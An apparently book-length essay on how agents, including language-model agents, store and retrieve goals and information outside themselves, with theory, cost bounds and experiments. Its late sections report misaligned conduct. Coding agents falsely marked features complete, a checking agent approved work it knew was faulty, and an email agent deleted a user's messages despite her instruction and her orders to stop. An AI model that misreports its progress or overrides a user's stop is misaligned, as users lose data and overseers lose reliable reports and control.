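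Each prompt already contains the relevant part of the transition table. The prompt for state A, for example, gives "write 0, move right, go to B" as the default result and "write 1, move right, go to A" as the result if the symbol is 1. The model only has to choose between them. In one of the fifteen states, both symbols have the same result, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans checked that the model answered all of them correctly. Because its answers did not vary, this proved that the whole system would imitate the machine for any number of steps.

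Schuurmans restricted the software to operations that a finite automaton can carry out, so that the software alone would not make the system universal. But a finite automaton with a 180-bit table could have replaced the language model. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can be the controller of a universal machine, but not that the controller has to be a language model.

It also shows how much depends on the controller. The same method did not succeed with every model Schuurmans tried. He could not get reliable responses to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so he had to rewrite them all without the "otherwise". These difficulties arose with models from 2022, but as with copying and inverting tables, the general point is that the same text in memory can lead to different behaviour in different models.

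Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, acknowledge that the software in the earlier experiment did some of the computing, and they give it less to do. The memory is now a single string of symbols. At each step the model reads the first two symbols in its window and outputs one or two more. The software adds these to the end of the string and moves the window forward by one symbol, so the string works like a ring that the model reads repeatedly.

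The researchers proved that 2,027 rules of this kind are enough to imitate the same universal machine, and they put all the rules in a prompt that accompanies every call to the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. The model now looks up every rule itself, but the rules come from the researchers' proof and the string remains outside the model. Because the window moves in only one direction, moving the simulated head one step to the right takes nearly a billion calls when the string has 1,000 symbols.

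Only sixteen of the 2,027 rules output two symbols. A step that outputs one symbol leaves the string the same length, since the window also moves past one symbol. Without the sixteen rules, the system could never use more memory than its input took up, so it would not be universal.

### What the context manager adds

Cui and colleagues generalise this comparison. They divide a system into a fixed transformer, a fixed rule for choosing the next token and a context manager, the software that decides what enters the window. They then ask how much the system can compute with different managers and the same kind of transformer:

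| What the context manager does | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| replaces the full window with a summary and reads on | at most what a finite automaton can |
| adds one token at the far end of the text per step | what a Turing machine can with memory proportional to its input |
| adds one or two tokens per step | anything computable |
| lets the model read and write an unlimited memory | anything computable |

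A summarising system has to fit everything it keeps from the past into the window, so it cannot check, for texts of every length, whether the second half is an exact copy of the first. A system that adds one token per step can make this check, and Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer with a two-token window can do anything possible with that much memory.

The limit on summarising would not affect a modern model with 1,000 lamps. A window of 100,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^500,000 possible contents, which leaves plenty of room for the lamp pattern. The model could still lose the pattern by writing a poor summary.

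Cui and colleagues add that an unrestricted context manager can make the question pointless. If the manager can run Python programs, the system can compute anything computable with any transformer, because the Python interpreter can do all the computing. So they analyze only managers that perform simple operations, such as moving the window or adding a token.

They conclude that the context manager affects a system's computational power more than the transformer does. This is right if power means which problems the system could solve with unlimited time. It doesn't follow that the transformer matters less to how well the system pursues a goal. Two transformers with the same manager may be able to solve the same problems in theory, even if only one follows its notes reliably.

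### An agent that does arithmetic step by step

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare a transformer on its own with one inside a loop in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that a lone transformer that calculates with a fixed number of digits cannot correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it can take in inputs of any length and write out its reasoning before it answers. The numbers encoding a token's position eventually repeat, and the weight the model gives some tokens becomes so small that it rounds to zero.

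Unlimited precision does not fully solve the problem. In a transformer with L layers, changing one token before the last in an input of length n changes the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which shrinks towards zero as the input grows. But one changed digit can alter the answer to a sum, however long the sum is. Qiao and colleagues infer that no such transformer can do arithmetic at every length while always preferring the right token by some fixed margin. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be universal without that margin.

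Their agent has a transformer that decides what to do next, another that does it, a memory and a few simple tools. They prove that for every Turing machine there is such an agent with the same outputs. The transformers grow with the machine's transition table but not with the input. The construction starts from a particular machine, so the theorem shows that each task has some controller, which may differ from task to task. If we apply the construction to a universal machine, though, it gives one fixed agent that can do every computable task when given a suitable description of it.

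Qiao and colleagues also tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. In one condition, a language model received the whole expression and had to answer in a single reply, with room for reasoning. In the other, the model worked as an agent. It chose the next operator, a tool fetched that operator and the two numbers beside it, the model calculated the result, and another tool wrote the result back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic, chose no operators and provided no feedback on whether the model was right.

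The model GLM4.5-air answered 72.92% of the expressions correctly on its own and 83.38% as an agent. Its errors changed in kind as well as number:

| Cause of failure | Single reply | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| wrong order of operations or wrong arithmetic | 341 | 126 |
| reply cut off or in the wrong format | 11 | 90 |
| Total | 352 | 216 |

Of the agent's 126 mathematical failures, 60 came from choosing the wrong operator and 66 from calculating incorrectly. In the loop, the model still chose the operators and did the calculations, but each task was small. The model also had to give many more replies in an exact format, and this requirement caused most of the new failures.

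The agent's advantage over the single reply grew with the length of the expression. With 30 operators, the agent was ahead by 35 percentage points for GLM4.5-air, 23 for Llama3.1-8B and 18 for Qwen3-8B. On short expressions, it sometimes matched the single reply or did worse. An agent that works through 30 operators makes about 60 calls to the model, and one uncorrected error makes the answer wrong. If each call independently went wrong 1% of the time, about 55% of the answers would be right.

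All three models were more than a year old by then and two of them were small, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. An expression with 30 operators also fits easily in the context window, so the experiment did not test what happens when a problem outgrows it. The agent did better because the memory kept an exact record of the unfinished calculation and the model had to deal with only one small piece at a time.

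## Access time and retrieval cost

The arithmetic agent needed about sixty calls to a language model for an expression that the model could also attempt in one. A proof of Turing-completeness establishes only that some machine will finish eventually, and puts no limit on the number of calls or steps. Small machines that take on the order of t^6 steps and larger ones that take t^2 are both universal. An agent that stores its goal on a tape has to read the tape repeatedly, so what it achieves in practice depends on how long each access takes.

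### Carrying the pattern to the lamps

The lamp agent finished in 3,003 steps partly because its head on the strip was separate from its place in the row, and it could move both at once. Suppose instead that it has only one head, and that the pattern fills squares 1 to 1,000 of a tape and the lamps occupy squares 1,001 to 2,000. The agent reads the first digit, walks 1,000 squares to the first lamp, sets it, and walks 999 squares back to the second digit. Setting all the lamps this way takes 1,000 trips of 1,000 squares to the right and 999 trips of 999 squares to the left, or 1,998,001 moves in all.

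If each digit is instead on the square just before its lamp, so that digits and lamps alternate, a single pass of 1,999 moves is enough. The pattern and the lamps are the same in both cases, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from where the digits are.

More internal memory also reduces the number of moves. If the agent memorises ten digits at a time and uses its other ten bits to count its moves between the two blocks, it makes 100 round trips instead of 1,000 and needs about 200,000 moves.

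### A lower bound from crossings

A cleverer transition table could not eliminate these trips. Only the controller crosses any boundary between two neighbouring squares, and it arrives in one of its 2^b states, so each crossing from left to right brings at most b bits. The squares to the right of the boundary change only while the head is among them, so the sequence of states in which the controller arrived determines everything that happens there.

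At the boundary between the pattern and the lamps, all N = 1,000 bits have to get across, which takes at least N/b crossings. At a boundary with k lamps to its right, k bits have to get across, and the same is true at a boundary with k digits to its left. Adding up the crossings at all the boundaries gives

(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) + N + (N − 1) + … + 2 + 1) / b = N²/b.

Each move crosses one boundary, so the agent needs at least about N²/b moves to the right, which is 50,000 if b is 20. The return journeys nearly double the total. Some patterns need fewer moves, but the average over all patterns cannot be much lower.

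Copying a string on a single tape takes quadratic time, a theorem that Shen (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, counts among the first results of computational complexity theory. To prove it, he imagines a "customs office" at a boundary on the tape that records the machine's state whenever it crosses from left to right. These records are enough to reconstruct the copied string, so if the string has no description shorter than itself, the records must be about as long as the string.

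So internal memory still determines the agent's speed. The tape lets a 20-bit agent produce every pattern, but those 20 bits are in the denominator of the time it needs. An agent with 1,000 spare bits could memorise the whole pattern and finish in one pass of 1,999 moves. Adding more blank tape would not reduce the number of moves the 20-bit agent needs.

### Random access and long addresses

A computer can read any address in its memory without passing through the ones before it. If the digits have addresses from 1 to 1,000, an agent at lamp 617 can ask for digit 617 and get it at once. The crossing argument then fails, because information no longer has to cross every boundary on the way. *On Superlinear Lower Bounds in Complexity Theory* reports that theorists can prove such lower bounds for models with local memory, but have none for models in which a machine can reach distant memory in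 one step.

The agent still has to supply the address. A thousand addresses take ten bits and a million take twenty, which is all the memory the lamp agent has. It could therefore address at most 1,048,576 items, and every other fixed controller has a limit too. The address has to be stored outside the controller, in a register that grows with the store. Schuurmans's system likewise kept the position of the simulated head in external memory. The controller then needs only a few fixed instructions, such as adding one to the address or using the item it has just read as the next address.

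Each extra bit in an address doubles the number of places it can specify, so a store of a billion items needs only 30-bit addresses. Writing out 30 bits is far quicker than walking past a billion squares. But Wells remarks that people do not have random access to the world around them, so an agent that keeps its notes in its surroundings may have to walk to them.

### Costs for a language-model agent

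Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out costs of this kind for agents built around a language model. Their model agent has an active context of at most C blocks of information and a persistent memory of at most S blocks. A controller moves blocks between the two but cannot create new ones, and a call to the language model can use only the blocks in the context.

One of the tasks Zhao and colleagues study is pointer chasing. Each of the n entries in a table gives the number of another entry, and the agent must start at entry 1, follow k pointers and report where it ends up. With random access, this takes k reads. They prove that if the table is stored on a tape in random order, and the agent reads only entries the chain has already led it to, it needs at least 3kn/256 head moves on average for k between 2 and n/4. The agent has to move this much because each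 pointer leads to a random place, typically a large fraction of the table's length away.

For 250 pointers in a table of 1,000 entries, the theorem gives a lower bound of only 2,930 moves. Two random places in such a table are about 333 squares apart on average, so following the 250 pointers takes roughly 83,000 moves.

Reading ahead can save many of these moves. An agent with enough internal memory can scan the whole table once, memorise it and follow the pointers without moving. An agent with less can choose some entries as landmarks and sweep the tape repeatedly until it knows which landmark follows each one on the chain and how many hops apart they are. It then jumps from landmark to landmark. With C blocks of context, this takes on the order of (n²/C) log C moves, which is much less than kn for a long chain.

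Zhao and colleagues conjecture that machines with little memory cannot do much better. Apart from the logarithm, their formula has the same form as the lamp bound, the square of the length divided by the internal memory. They also approach the conjecture the same way, by asking how much information a machine can carry across a cut in the tape.

How an agent can access a store can matter more than the store's size. Suppose 1,000 different cards arrive one at a time, and the agent must then hand them out in the same order. If its only store is a stack, it must be able to hold 501 cards itself, even if the stack has no height limit. Once all the cards have arrived, some card is at the bottom of the stack. When the agent put that card down, the stack was empty, so it had been holding that card and every earlier one. When it picks the card up again, it must hold that card and every later one.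 These two groups total 1,001 cards, because the bottom card is in both, so one group has at least 501. An agent with random access never needs to hold more than one card.

A language model also has to receive its context afresh at each call. In a chain of n steps that each depend on the one before, an agent sends n(n + 1)/2 blocks in total if it resends the whole history at each step, but only n if it sends just the latest result. For 1,000 steps, that is 500,500 blocks versus 1,000. In other tasks, the traffic depends on the context size, C. To fill in an n × n grid whose cells each depend on the cells above and to the left, the agent must make on the order of n²/C transfers, so doubling the context roughly halves the traffic.

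An agent that has not kept a result may have to work it out again. Zhao and colleagues analyse a job with two chains of n steps, in which the second chain uses the results of the first in a scrambled order. The number of model calls this takes is on the order of

n²/(C + S) + n.

With n = 1,024, a context of 16 blocks and no persistent memory, the formula gives about 67,000 calls, ignoring constant factors. If the agent can store all the results of the first chain, 2,047 calls are enough. C and S appear only as a sum, so a block of storage outside the agent saves about as many calls as a block inside, although external storage also requires transfers. Of these results, this one supports the tape view best, because external storage makes the agent faster as well as giving it more room.

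### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested some of their predictions on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They linked mathematics problems into chains of 16, in which each problem needed the answer to the one before, and ran 70 chains in several ways:

| How the agent worked | Input tokens per chain | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| whole chain in one call | 1,311 | 65 of 70 |
| one problem per call, with the full history | 35,124 | 67 of 70 |
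| one problem per call, with only the results it needed and a check of each answer | 3,217 | 70 of 70 |

Sending only what each step needed cut the input by a factor of about 11. The saving is smaller if the provider reuses its processing of text shared by successive calls, which reduced the factor from 11 to 3 on a separate set of chains. The perfect score may be due more to the checking than to the shorter input, and a difference of five chains could be chance.

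The single call used the least input. Sixteen problems fit easily in the context window, so the model did not need to fetch anything. External memory mostly adds overhead when an agent's task fits in its context window. The experiments do not show how GPT-6 Astra performs with sequential storage, since Zhao and colleagues ran the pointer task only in a simulator.

A second group of tests concerned errors. The model had to carry a number of up to 16 digits through 16 steps of arithmetic, and without checks it succeeded in 51 of 100 chains. An agent can instead store a verified value outside itself, check its work every k steps, and go back to the stored value if the check fails. If each step fails with probability ε and a check costs as much as c steps, the expected cost of n steps is

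T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k).

Checking more often adds work but reduces how much is lost when something goes wrong. The measured error rate was about 4.9% per step. For checks that took as much work as 1, 4 and 16 steps, the formula correctly predicted that the best of the intervals tested would be 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively. The checker in these runs was a program that made no mistakes, and some tasks don't allow for one.

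### Fetching a known item and finding the right one

In all of these tasks the agent knows which item it wants. *Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) shows why this matters. It treats the context window as a small, fast cache and the external memory as a disk, and proposes a separate network that decides which blocks to bring in, keep or drop. It also restates the proof that a language model with external memory can imitate any Turing machine, on conditions that include the agent being able to fetch the block at a given address, exactly and in a fixed number of queries. Chen and Liu call this "a different retrieval regime from approximate semantic search", in which an agent looks for text similar in meaning to its query. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an agent that finds its notes by semantic search.

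Chen and Liu define the block an agent needs at a given step as the one that would most reduce the model's uncertainty about its next token. To be certain of finding it, the agent would have to try every block in the store, which is intractable if the store is large. In practice it can score only a short list of candidates. If the needed block is on the list 95% of the time, the agent will lack it at about 500 of every 10,000 steps.

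The agent must also choose what to drop when the window is full. The best rule is to drop the block whose next use is furthest in the future, but this requires knowing the future. A common substitute is to drop the block that has gone unused for longest. If a job cycles through nine blocks and the window holds eight, the substitute always drops the block the job needs next, so every request misses. The best rule would miss about one request in eight.

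Ordinary requests are easier to handle than worst-case ones. Chen and Liu simulated 5,000 requests for 64 blocks, with a set of 16 popular blocks that changed every 500 requests. With room for eight blocks, the common rule missed 22.6% of requests and the best rule missed 12.1%. They didn't test the rules with a real language model, so it is unclear how much a better rule would improve an agent's work.

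The difference between fetching a known entry and finding a relevant one is especially important for goals. An agent that wants the setting for lamp 617 knows which entry to ask for. But suppose page 3,000 of its notes says to leave a lamp dark if a bird is nesting in it. When the agent comes across a nest, it has no reason to turn to that page unless something connects the page with nests. It may light the lamp even though its notes record the goal in full and its memory has correctly returned every page it asked for. Experimenters have measured retrieval failures in deployed agents.

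Exceptions like this are easy to miss because they rarely apply and the agent cannot tell beforehand when they will. It could avoid missing them by reading all 3,000 pages before each of the 1,000 lamps, but it would have to read three million pages in total.

### Physical limits on storage and delay

Constant-time random access is an idealisation too, because no signal travels faster than light and a bounded region can presumably hold only a finite amount of information. *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) explains why both limits are needed. If density had no limit, we could make machines of size 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and fit infinitely many of them, or an unlimited tape, into a small space. With a limit on density, some machines must be arbitrarily far away, and with a limit on speed as well, signals from some of them would arrive too late.

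A store of n bits therefore needs a volume proportional to n, and the delay in reaching its furthest parts grows at least as fast as the cube root of n. ACCU's *Hard Upper Limit on Memory Latency* calculates that a silicon memory of 2^100 bytes would need a sphere at least 3.7 metres in radius, which is about one bit per atom. Light takes about 25 nanoseconds to travel that distance and back, more than a hundred cycles of a 5 GHz processor. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* accordingly recommends a larger computer for jobs that need a lot of memory and a more compact one for jobs whose steps must run in sequence.

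Actual memories slow down much sooner. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that a clock cycle had already become far too short for a signal to cross a whole chip. *Beyond Time Complexity* (2022) finds that on two modern processors, access time rises roughly with the square root of the amount of data, up to about 2 megabytes, as the data spill into larger and slower stores. *Scalable String and Suffix Sorting* (2018) reports that random access was still getting slower in arrays of more than a gigabyte. This happens because a computer has to translate each address a program uses into a physical location, using tables that are also kept in memory. The larger the array, the more often the computer has to fetch part of a table from slow memory before it can fetch the item.

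None of this matters for 1,000 lamps, and the minimum delay grows only as the cube root of the store's size. Making a store a billion times larger multiplies that delay by a thousand, whereas on a tape it multiplies the longest walk by a billion. But the delay still has no upper limit if the store is unlimited.

### Layout, indexes and compression

Defenders of the tape view can reply that engineers have worked around slow storage for decades. These workarounds do make many goals achievable, but each relies on some property of the goal.

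Layout helps when the order of use is known in advance. With the lamps it saves a factor of a thousand, and an agent that records the pattern itself can put each digit beside its lamp from the start. If the agent finds the digits already in a separate block, it has to carry the same bits over the same distances to rearrange them. Layout is also less useful for the two chains in Zhao and colleagues' job. A tape can hold the first chain's results in the order the agent produces them or the order it uses them, so the head has to jump around either when it writes or when it reads.

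An index helps when the agent can name what it needs. The agent can find any name in a sorted list of a million with about twenty comparisons, and the list can also be stored outside the agent. An index entry for "nest" that points to page 3,000 would save the birds, provided that whoever made the index thought to include it.

An index doesn't help with a question that depends on every item. Zhao and colleagues compare two tasks. An agent picking out one of m blocks by its number has to look at only two blocks (the one with the number and the one it picks), but an agent finding the parity of all m blocks has to look at every one. If the agent must light an extra lamp when the pattern has an odd number of 1s, it has to read all 1,000 digits. It could have tracked the parity with a single bit while recording the digits, but only if it had known then that it would need it.

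Compression helps when the goal has regularity, because the crossing bound depends on how much information has to cross, not on the number of digits. If only ten of the lamps should be on, for example, the agent can skip every 0 and walk to the row only when it reads a 1. This takes about 21,000 moves, less than half the bound for a typical pattern. An arbitrary pattern offers no such saving, since hardly any patterns have a description much shorter than themselves. Most goals people set are probably closer to the regular kind, but exploiting the regularity may take a lot of computation.

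### Goals that are short to write and infeasible to pursue

Some goals would be intractable even with fast storage. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, imagines an agent that wants the SHA512 hash of a digitised representation of the universe's quantum state to be 0 as often as possible. SHA512 is a public procedure that quickly turns any data into a string of 512 bits, but nobody knows a practical way to find data that produce a chosen string. Yudkowsky calls the goal exceptionally intractable and says we could not work out how to achieve it even if aliens offered to pay us.

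In a version that is easier to analyse, the goal is to set the 1,000 lamps to any pattern whose SHA512 hash is all zeros. If the hash behaves like a random function, about 2^488 patterns qualify, and the agent can check any pattern in a moment. But it should expect to try about 2^512 patterns, or roughly 10^154, before finding one that qualifies.

An arbitrary lamp pattern takes 1,000 bits to write down and, with a good layout, 2,000 moves to carry out. The hash goal fits on one line but takes more steps than any physical agent could perform. The length of a goal's description is therefore a poor guide to how many steps the goal takes, and a tape only makes room for longer descriptions.

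Yudkowsky allows for such cases by stating the orthogonality thesis as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." The weak form is that if a goal is tractable, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not face any difficulty beyond those of the goal itself. The hash goal is not a counterexample to either form because it is not tractable.

Slow retrieval seems to be a bigger problem for the strong form, but it doesn't refute it, because the thesis requires only that some agent can pursue the goal without extra difficulty. A 20-bit agent that has to fetch its pattern from a distant block does face extra difficulty, but this comes from its own small memory and not from the lamps. An agent with 1,000 spare bits can avoid it. Armstrong similarly sets aside agents that need twenty years each time they check their goal. It does not follow that an agent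 of a given size can pursue every tractable goal without extra difficulty.

### Goals with deadlines

Without a time limit, the 20-bit agent can set any pattern, however the tape is arranged. Now suppose that the pattern and the lamps are in separate blocks, and that the agent makes 1,000 moves a second and must set all the lamps correctly within 20 seconds. This allows it 20,000 moves. By the crossing bound, a 20-bit controller needs at least about 50,000 moves for a typical pattern, so it can't meet the deadline with any transition table. A controller would need at least about 50 bits to do so. Adding a deadline to the goal therefore restores the limit that the tape had removed.

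Some agents must meet repeated deadlines. Suppose a caller may name any lamp at any moment, and the agent must report that lamp's recorded digit within 100 moves. From any position, its head can reach at most 201 squares in that time, so most of the 1,000 digits are too far away.

An agent can still achieve some goals that need unlimited memory. The perfect-square agent responds to each observation in a single step, even though its tape keeps growing, because the tape square it has to read next is always beside its head. Access time becomes a problem when an agent may suddenly need any part of its record.

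Random access lets the agent reach more of its memory, but only within a finite distance. If the agent must answer within a microsecond, it can use only data stored within 150 metres, because a signal travelling at the speed of light must reach the store and return in that time. At one bit per silicon atom, a sphere of that radius holds about 8 × 10^34 bytes.

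## Experiments on agents that keep information outside themselves

The lamp agent's builders wrote its transition table, including the rules for making and reading marks. An agent that learns has to discover such rules itself, and a language model learns them in training, if at all. Only experiments can show whether these agents use external storage in place of internal memory, and whether they follow goals they find there.

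If the lamp agent sets the wrong pattern, the cause may be a failure of storage, retrieval or policy. In a storage failure, the goal is missing from the external store or wrong there, as when someone has smudged the strip. In a retrieval failure, the store holds the right goal, but it does not reach the controller when it matters, as when the head is on the wrong square. In a policy failure, the controller receives the goal but does something else, as when the table inverts what it reads. More tape helps only with storage failures. *Understanding the context development lifecycle*, from the consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts the failures of coding agents in much the same way, because each needs a different remedy.

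### A cart with one bit of memory

In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling trained agents that chose every action from their current observation. That observation included an external memory bit, which the agents could set and clear.

In one task, a cart had to drive along a track from an unloading point to a loading point and back. The cart could not see whether it was carrying a load, so in the middle of the track it could not tell which way to go. It can solve this with one bit of memory, which it sets at the unloading point and clears at the loading point. The cart drives right while the bit is set and left while it is clear.

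Peshkin and colleagues compared two learning methods, SARSA and a version of VAPS, over 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. On a track with five places, both methods usually found the shortest solution, nine steps. The researchers then added a second loading point where the cart received a punishment. VAPS still came close to the best policy every time, but SARSA did not. Peshkin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods respond to a wrong load. SARSA penalizes every choice that led to it equally, while VAPS penalizes the unusual choice most. The agents had the same bit under both methods and could always see it, so the policy failure came from the way the agent learned.

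The researchers made each change to the bit a separate action, which takes a step. Letting the agent move and write at once would multiply the number of possible actions by 2^L for a store of L bits. No learner could try them all with 1,000 bits, which is a good reason to give an agent a head that changes one square at a time.

### A visible path in place of learned weights

The cart's designers provided its bit to serve as memory. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, asked whether ordinary features of an environment can also serve as memory. They call an observation o an artifact of a different observation o′ if the agent sees o only after having seen o′. Their example is a reader, Alice, who folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she sees a folded page, she knows she has seen it unfolded before.

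They prove that artifacts make part of an agent's history redundant. Let H be a history of m observations that contains an artifact and the earlier observation R that it reveals, and let H′ be the same history without R. Then H′ predicts the next observation, O, as well as H does. The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(O; H) = I(O; H′) + I(O; R | H′).

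The last term is the information R would add to H′. It is zero because H′ still contains the artifact, which determines R. A history with k artifacts of different observations can lose k observations in this way.

The proof assumes that the artifact also fixes the place of R in the history, which is slightly more than the definition provides. For example, Alice can infer from a folded corner that the page was once flat, but not necessarily when. The theorem also does not establish that a learning agent will use the redundancy.

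To find out, Martin and colleagues put agents in a grid of 13 by 13 cells. An agent received a reward of 1 each time it reached a goal cell and then went back to the start. It could not see the goal, the walls or its own position. Each cell had a faint pattern of black and white pixels, and the agent saw the nine cells around it as an image of 24 by 24 pixels. The simplest agents rated each possible move by a weighted sum of pixels, and the researchers varied the number of weights per move from 16 to 576. In some runs a line along the shortest path to the goal was visible; other runs had different marks or none. The averages below, each from thirty runs, give the number of times the agent reached the goal:

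| Visible in the grid | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no marks | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
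| geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| the agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path performed more than three times as well as one with 64 weights that could not, and about as well as one with 400. Martin and colleagues say that an agent externalises memory when it needs less capacity to reach the same performance with an artifact than without one. By this measure, the comparison with 64 weights implies that the environment replaced up to 48 weights per move.

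For simple agents with 16 weights, the random path gave a slightly lower average than an empty grid, and the landmarks made almost no difference. Larger simple agents benefited even from the random path. They cannot have been merely following it, so they presumably used it to recognise where they were. Martin and colleagues also trained neural networks of eight sizes. Smaller networks given the path that veers away from the goal never significantly outperformed larger ones in the empty grid.

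The 16-weight agent struggled with the random path even though the line was still there, so storage had not failed. It is hard to tell whether the problem was retrieval or policy, because the researchers reduced the number of weights by cropping the image. An agent with 16 weights saw only a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the middle of the view, so it had poorer sight as well as less memory.

In this experiment, "memory" means the learned skill of knowing which way to go from each place, which is stored in the weights. An agent that could see and tell apart all the patterns would not have to remember its past, because each cell has its own pattern. The line makes much of the learned skill unnecessary, so outside information still replaces information the agent would otherwise store. The lamp agent is different because it has to remember a pattern it saw once.

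The fading trail comes closer to a tape, because the agent's own movements produced it. An agent with 256 weights did better with the trail than one with 400 weights did without it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the 400-weight agent had a lower average than the 256-weight agent even when both were in the empty grid. The agents also did not choose to write anything, since the environment drew the trail wherever they went and the reward did not encourage them to leave one.

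The line marked a path to the goal, but the reward determined what these agents learned to seek. If the researchers had moved the reward to another corner and kept the line in place, a capable agent would have learned to stop following the line. The experiment therefore supports the view that external storage can replace an agent's internal memory, but it leaves open whether an agent can also store its goals externally.

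### Feature lists and progress notes

Language-model agents keep their goals outside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and manages the state. A person writes down the job they want done, and the harness, which includes the context manager, adds this text to the model's prompt at each call.

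These agents often use separate software for storage and retrieval. Lin (2025), in *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*, describes a Google toolkit that keeps a full record of each session and assembles a smaller "working context" from it for every call. A goal could therefore be in the session record but missing from the text given to the model.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with jobs that last for hours or days and span many context windows. According to a summary with the same title, later sessions of an agent would see that much of the work existed and wrongly declare the whole project finished. This looks like a storage failure, because the files showed what earlier sessions had built but no file recorded what remained.

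Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session write a list of required features, often more than 200, a progress log, and a script that starts the program and runs basic tests. Later sessions implement one feature at a time. The training company JR Academy reports that the list is in JSON, a rigid data format, because the model is less likely to overwrite it inappropriately. An agent may change an entry's "passes" field to true but must not remove or edit the tests.

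The rule protects the goal from the agent pursuing it, much as a checksum would protect the lamp agent's strip, but it doesn't ensure that the entries are true. Agents often marked features as complete after testing only parts of the program, even though a user would have found the features broken. This is a policy error by the agent that marks the feature, but it becomes a storage error in the next session, when the agent reads a false entry it has no particular reason to doubt.

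*Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), a later account by Anthropic, describes a more elaborate system of three agents that communicated through files. An engineer asked in one sentence for a program for making retro video games. The first agent expanded the request into a specification with 16 features, the second wrote the code in ten stages, and the third used the program as a player would and checked it against written criteria, 27 of them for one stage. A single agent given the same sentence produced a program in which the game did not respond to the controls. The larger system's game was playable, but the system cost over twenty times as much.

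One comparison cannot separate the effect of the written specification from the effects of the checking and the extra computation. But the engineer found that without the planning agent, the coding agent attempted less and built programs with fewer features. A longer written goal led to more ambitious work, which is some evidence that these agents follow the goals in their files.

Agents do not reliably follow the criteria they are given. Early versions of the checking agent found real faults, reasoned that the faults didn't matter, and approved the work. They had the criteria, so this was a policy failure, and the engineer had to rewrite the agent's instructions several times to correct it. In another policy failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window. The harness handled this by starting a fresh agent from a handoff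 file. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not stop early, so the engineer removed the restarts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes more generally that a harness is built on assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve.

### An instruction lost in compression

When a conversation outgrows the context window, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Anthropic says that an agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

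In February 2026, an agent seems to have lost a standing instruction in this way. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was managing her email with OpenClaw, an agent program that runs on the user's own computer. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete in one inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting them anyway. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only a reported attempt to delete her emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

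The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. If she is right, the first failure was in storage, because the summary kept the task but not the condition on it, and the agent then pursued a simpler goal than the one she had set.

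Compaction of the earlier conversation cannot explain why the agent ignored two new orders to stop, which Yue sent in different words while it was deleting. Either these messages did not reach the model while it was busy, which would be a retrieval failure, or they did and it continued regardless. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act, it replied that it did. This is weak evidence that the instruction had survived, because her question reminded the agent of it.

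Repeated compaction makes such losses more likely over a long job, since each summary is a summary of the last one. If an instruction has a 99% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving a hundred is about 37%. A harness can avoid this by keeping the instruction in a file and putting a fresh copy into the context after each compaction.

The developer rulestack tested a coding agent that works this way in *What survives /compact in Claude Code* (2026). The main file of standing instructions came back after all eight compactions. The text of a "skill", a set of instructions that the developer had called up earlier in the session, was missing after two of the eight. Eight trials are too few to estimate a rate, since even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about a third. But the test indicates that an instruction's chance of survival depends on where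 it is stored.

A goal can also remain in the store and become wrong. In *Working with Contexts*, Breunig quotes a Google DeepMind report on an agent that used Gemini 2.5 to play Pokémon. The agent's context had sections for its goals and for a summary of the game so far. Sometimes the agent wrote false information about the game into these sections and then spent a long time pursuing impossible goals. Retrieval and policy still worked as they should after the mistake, so the agent kept reading its false notes and following them.

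### Goals in plain view

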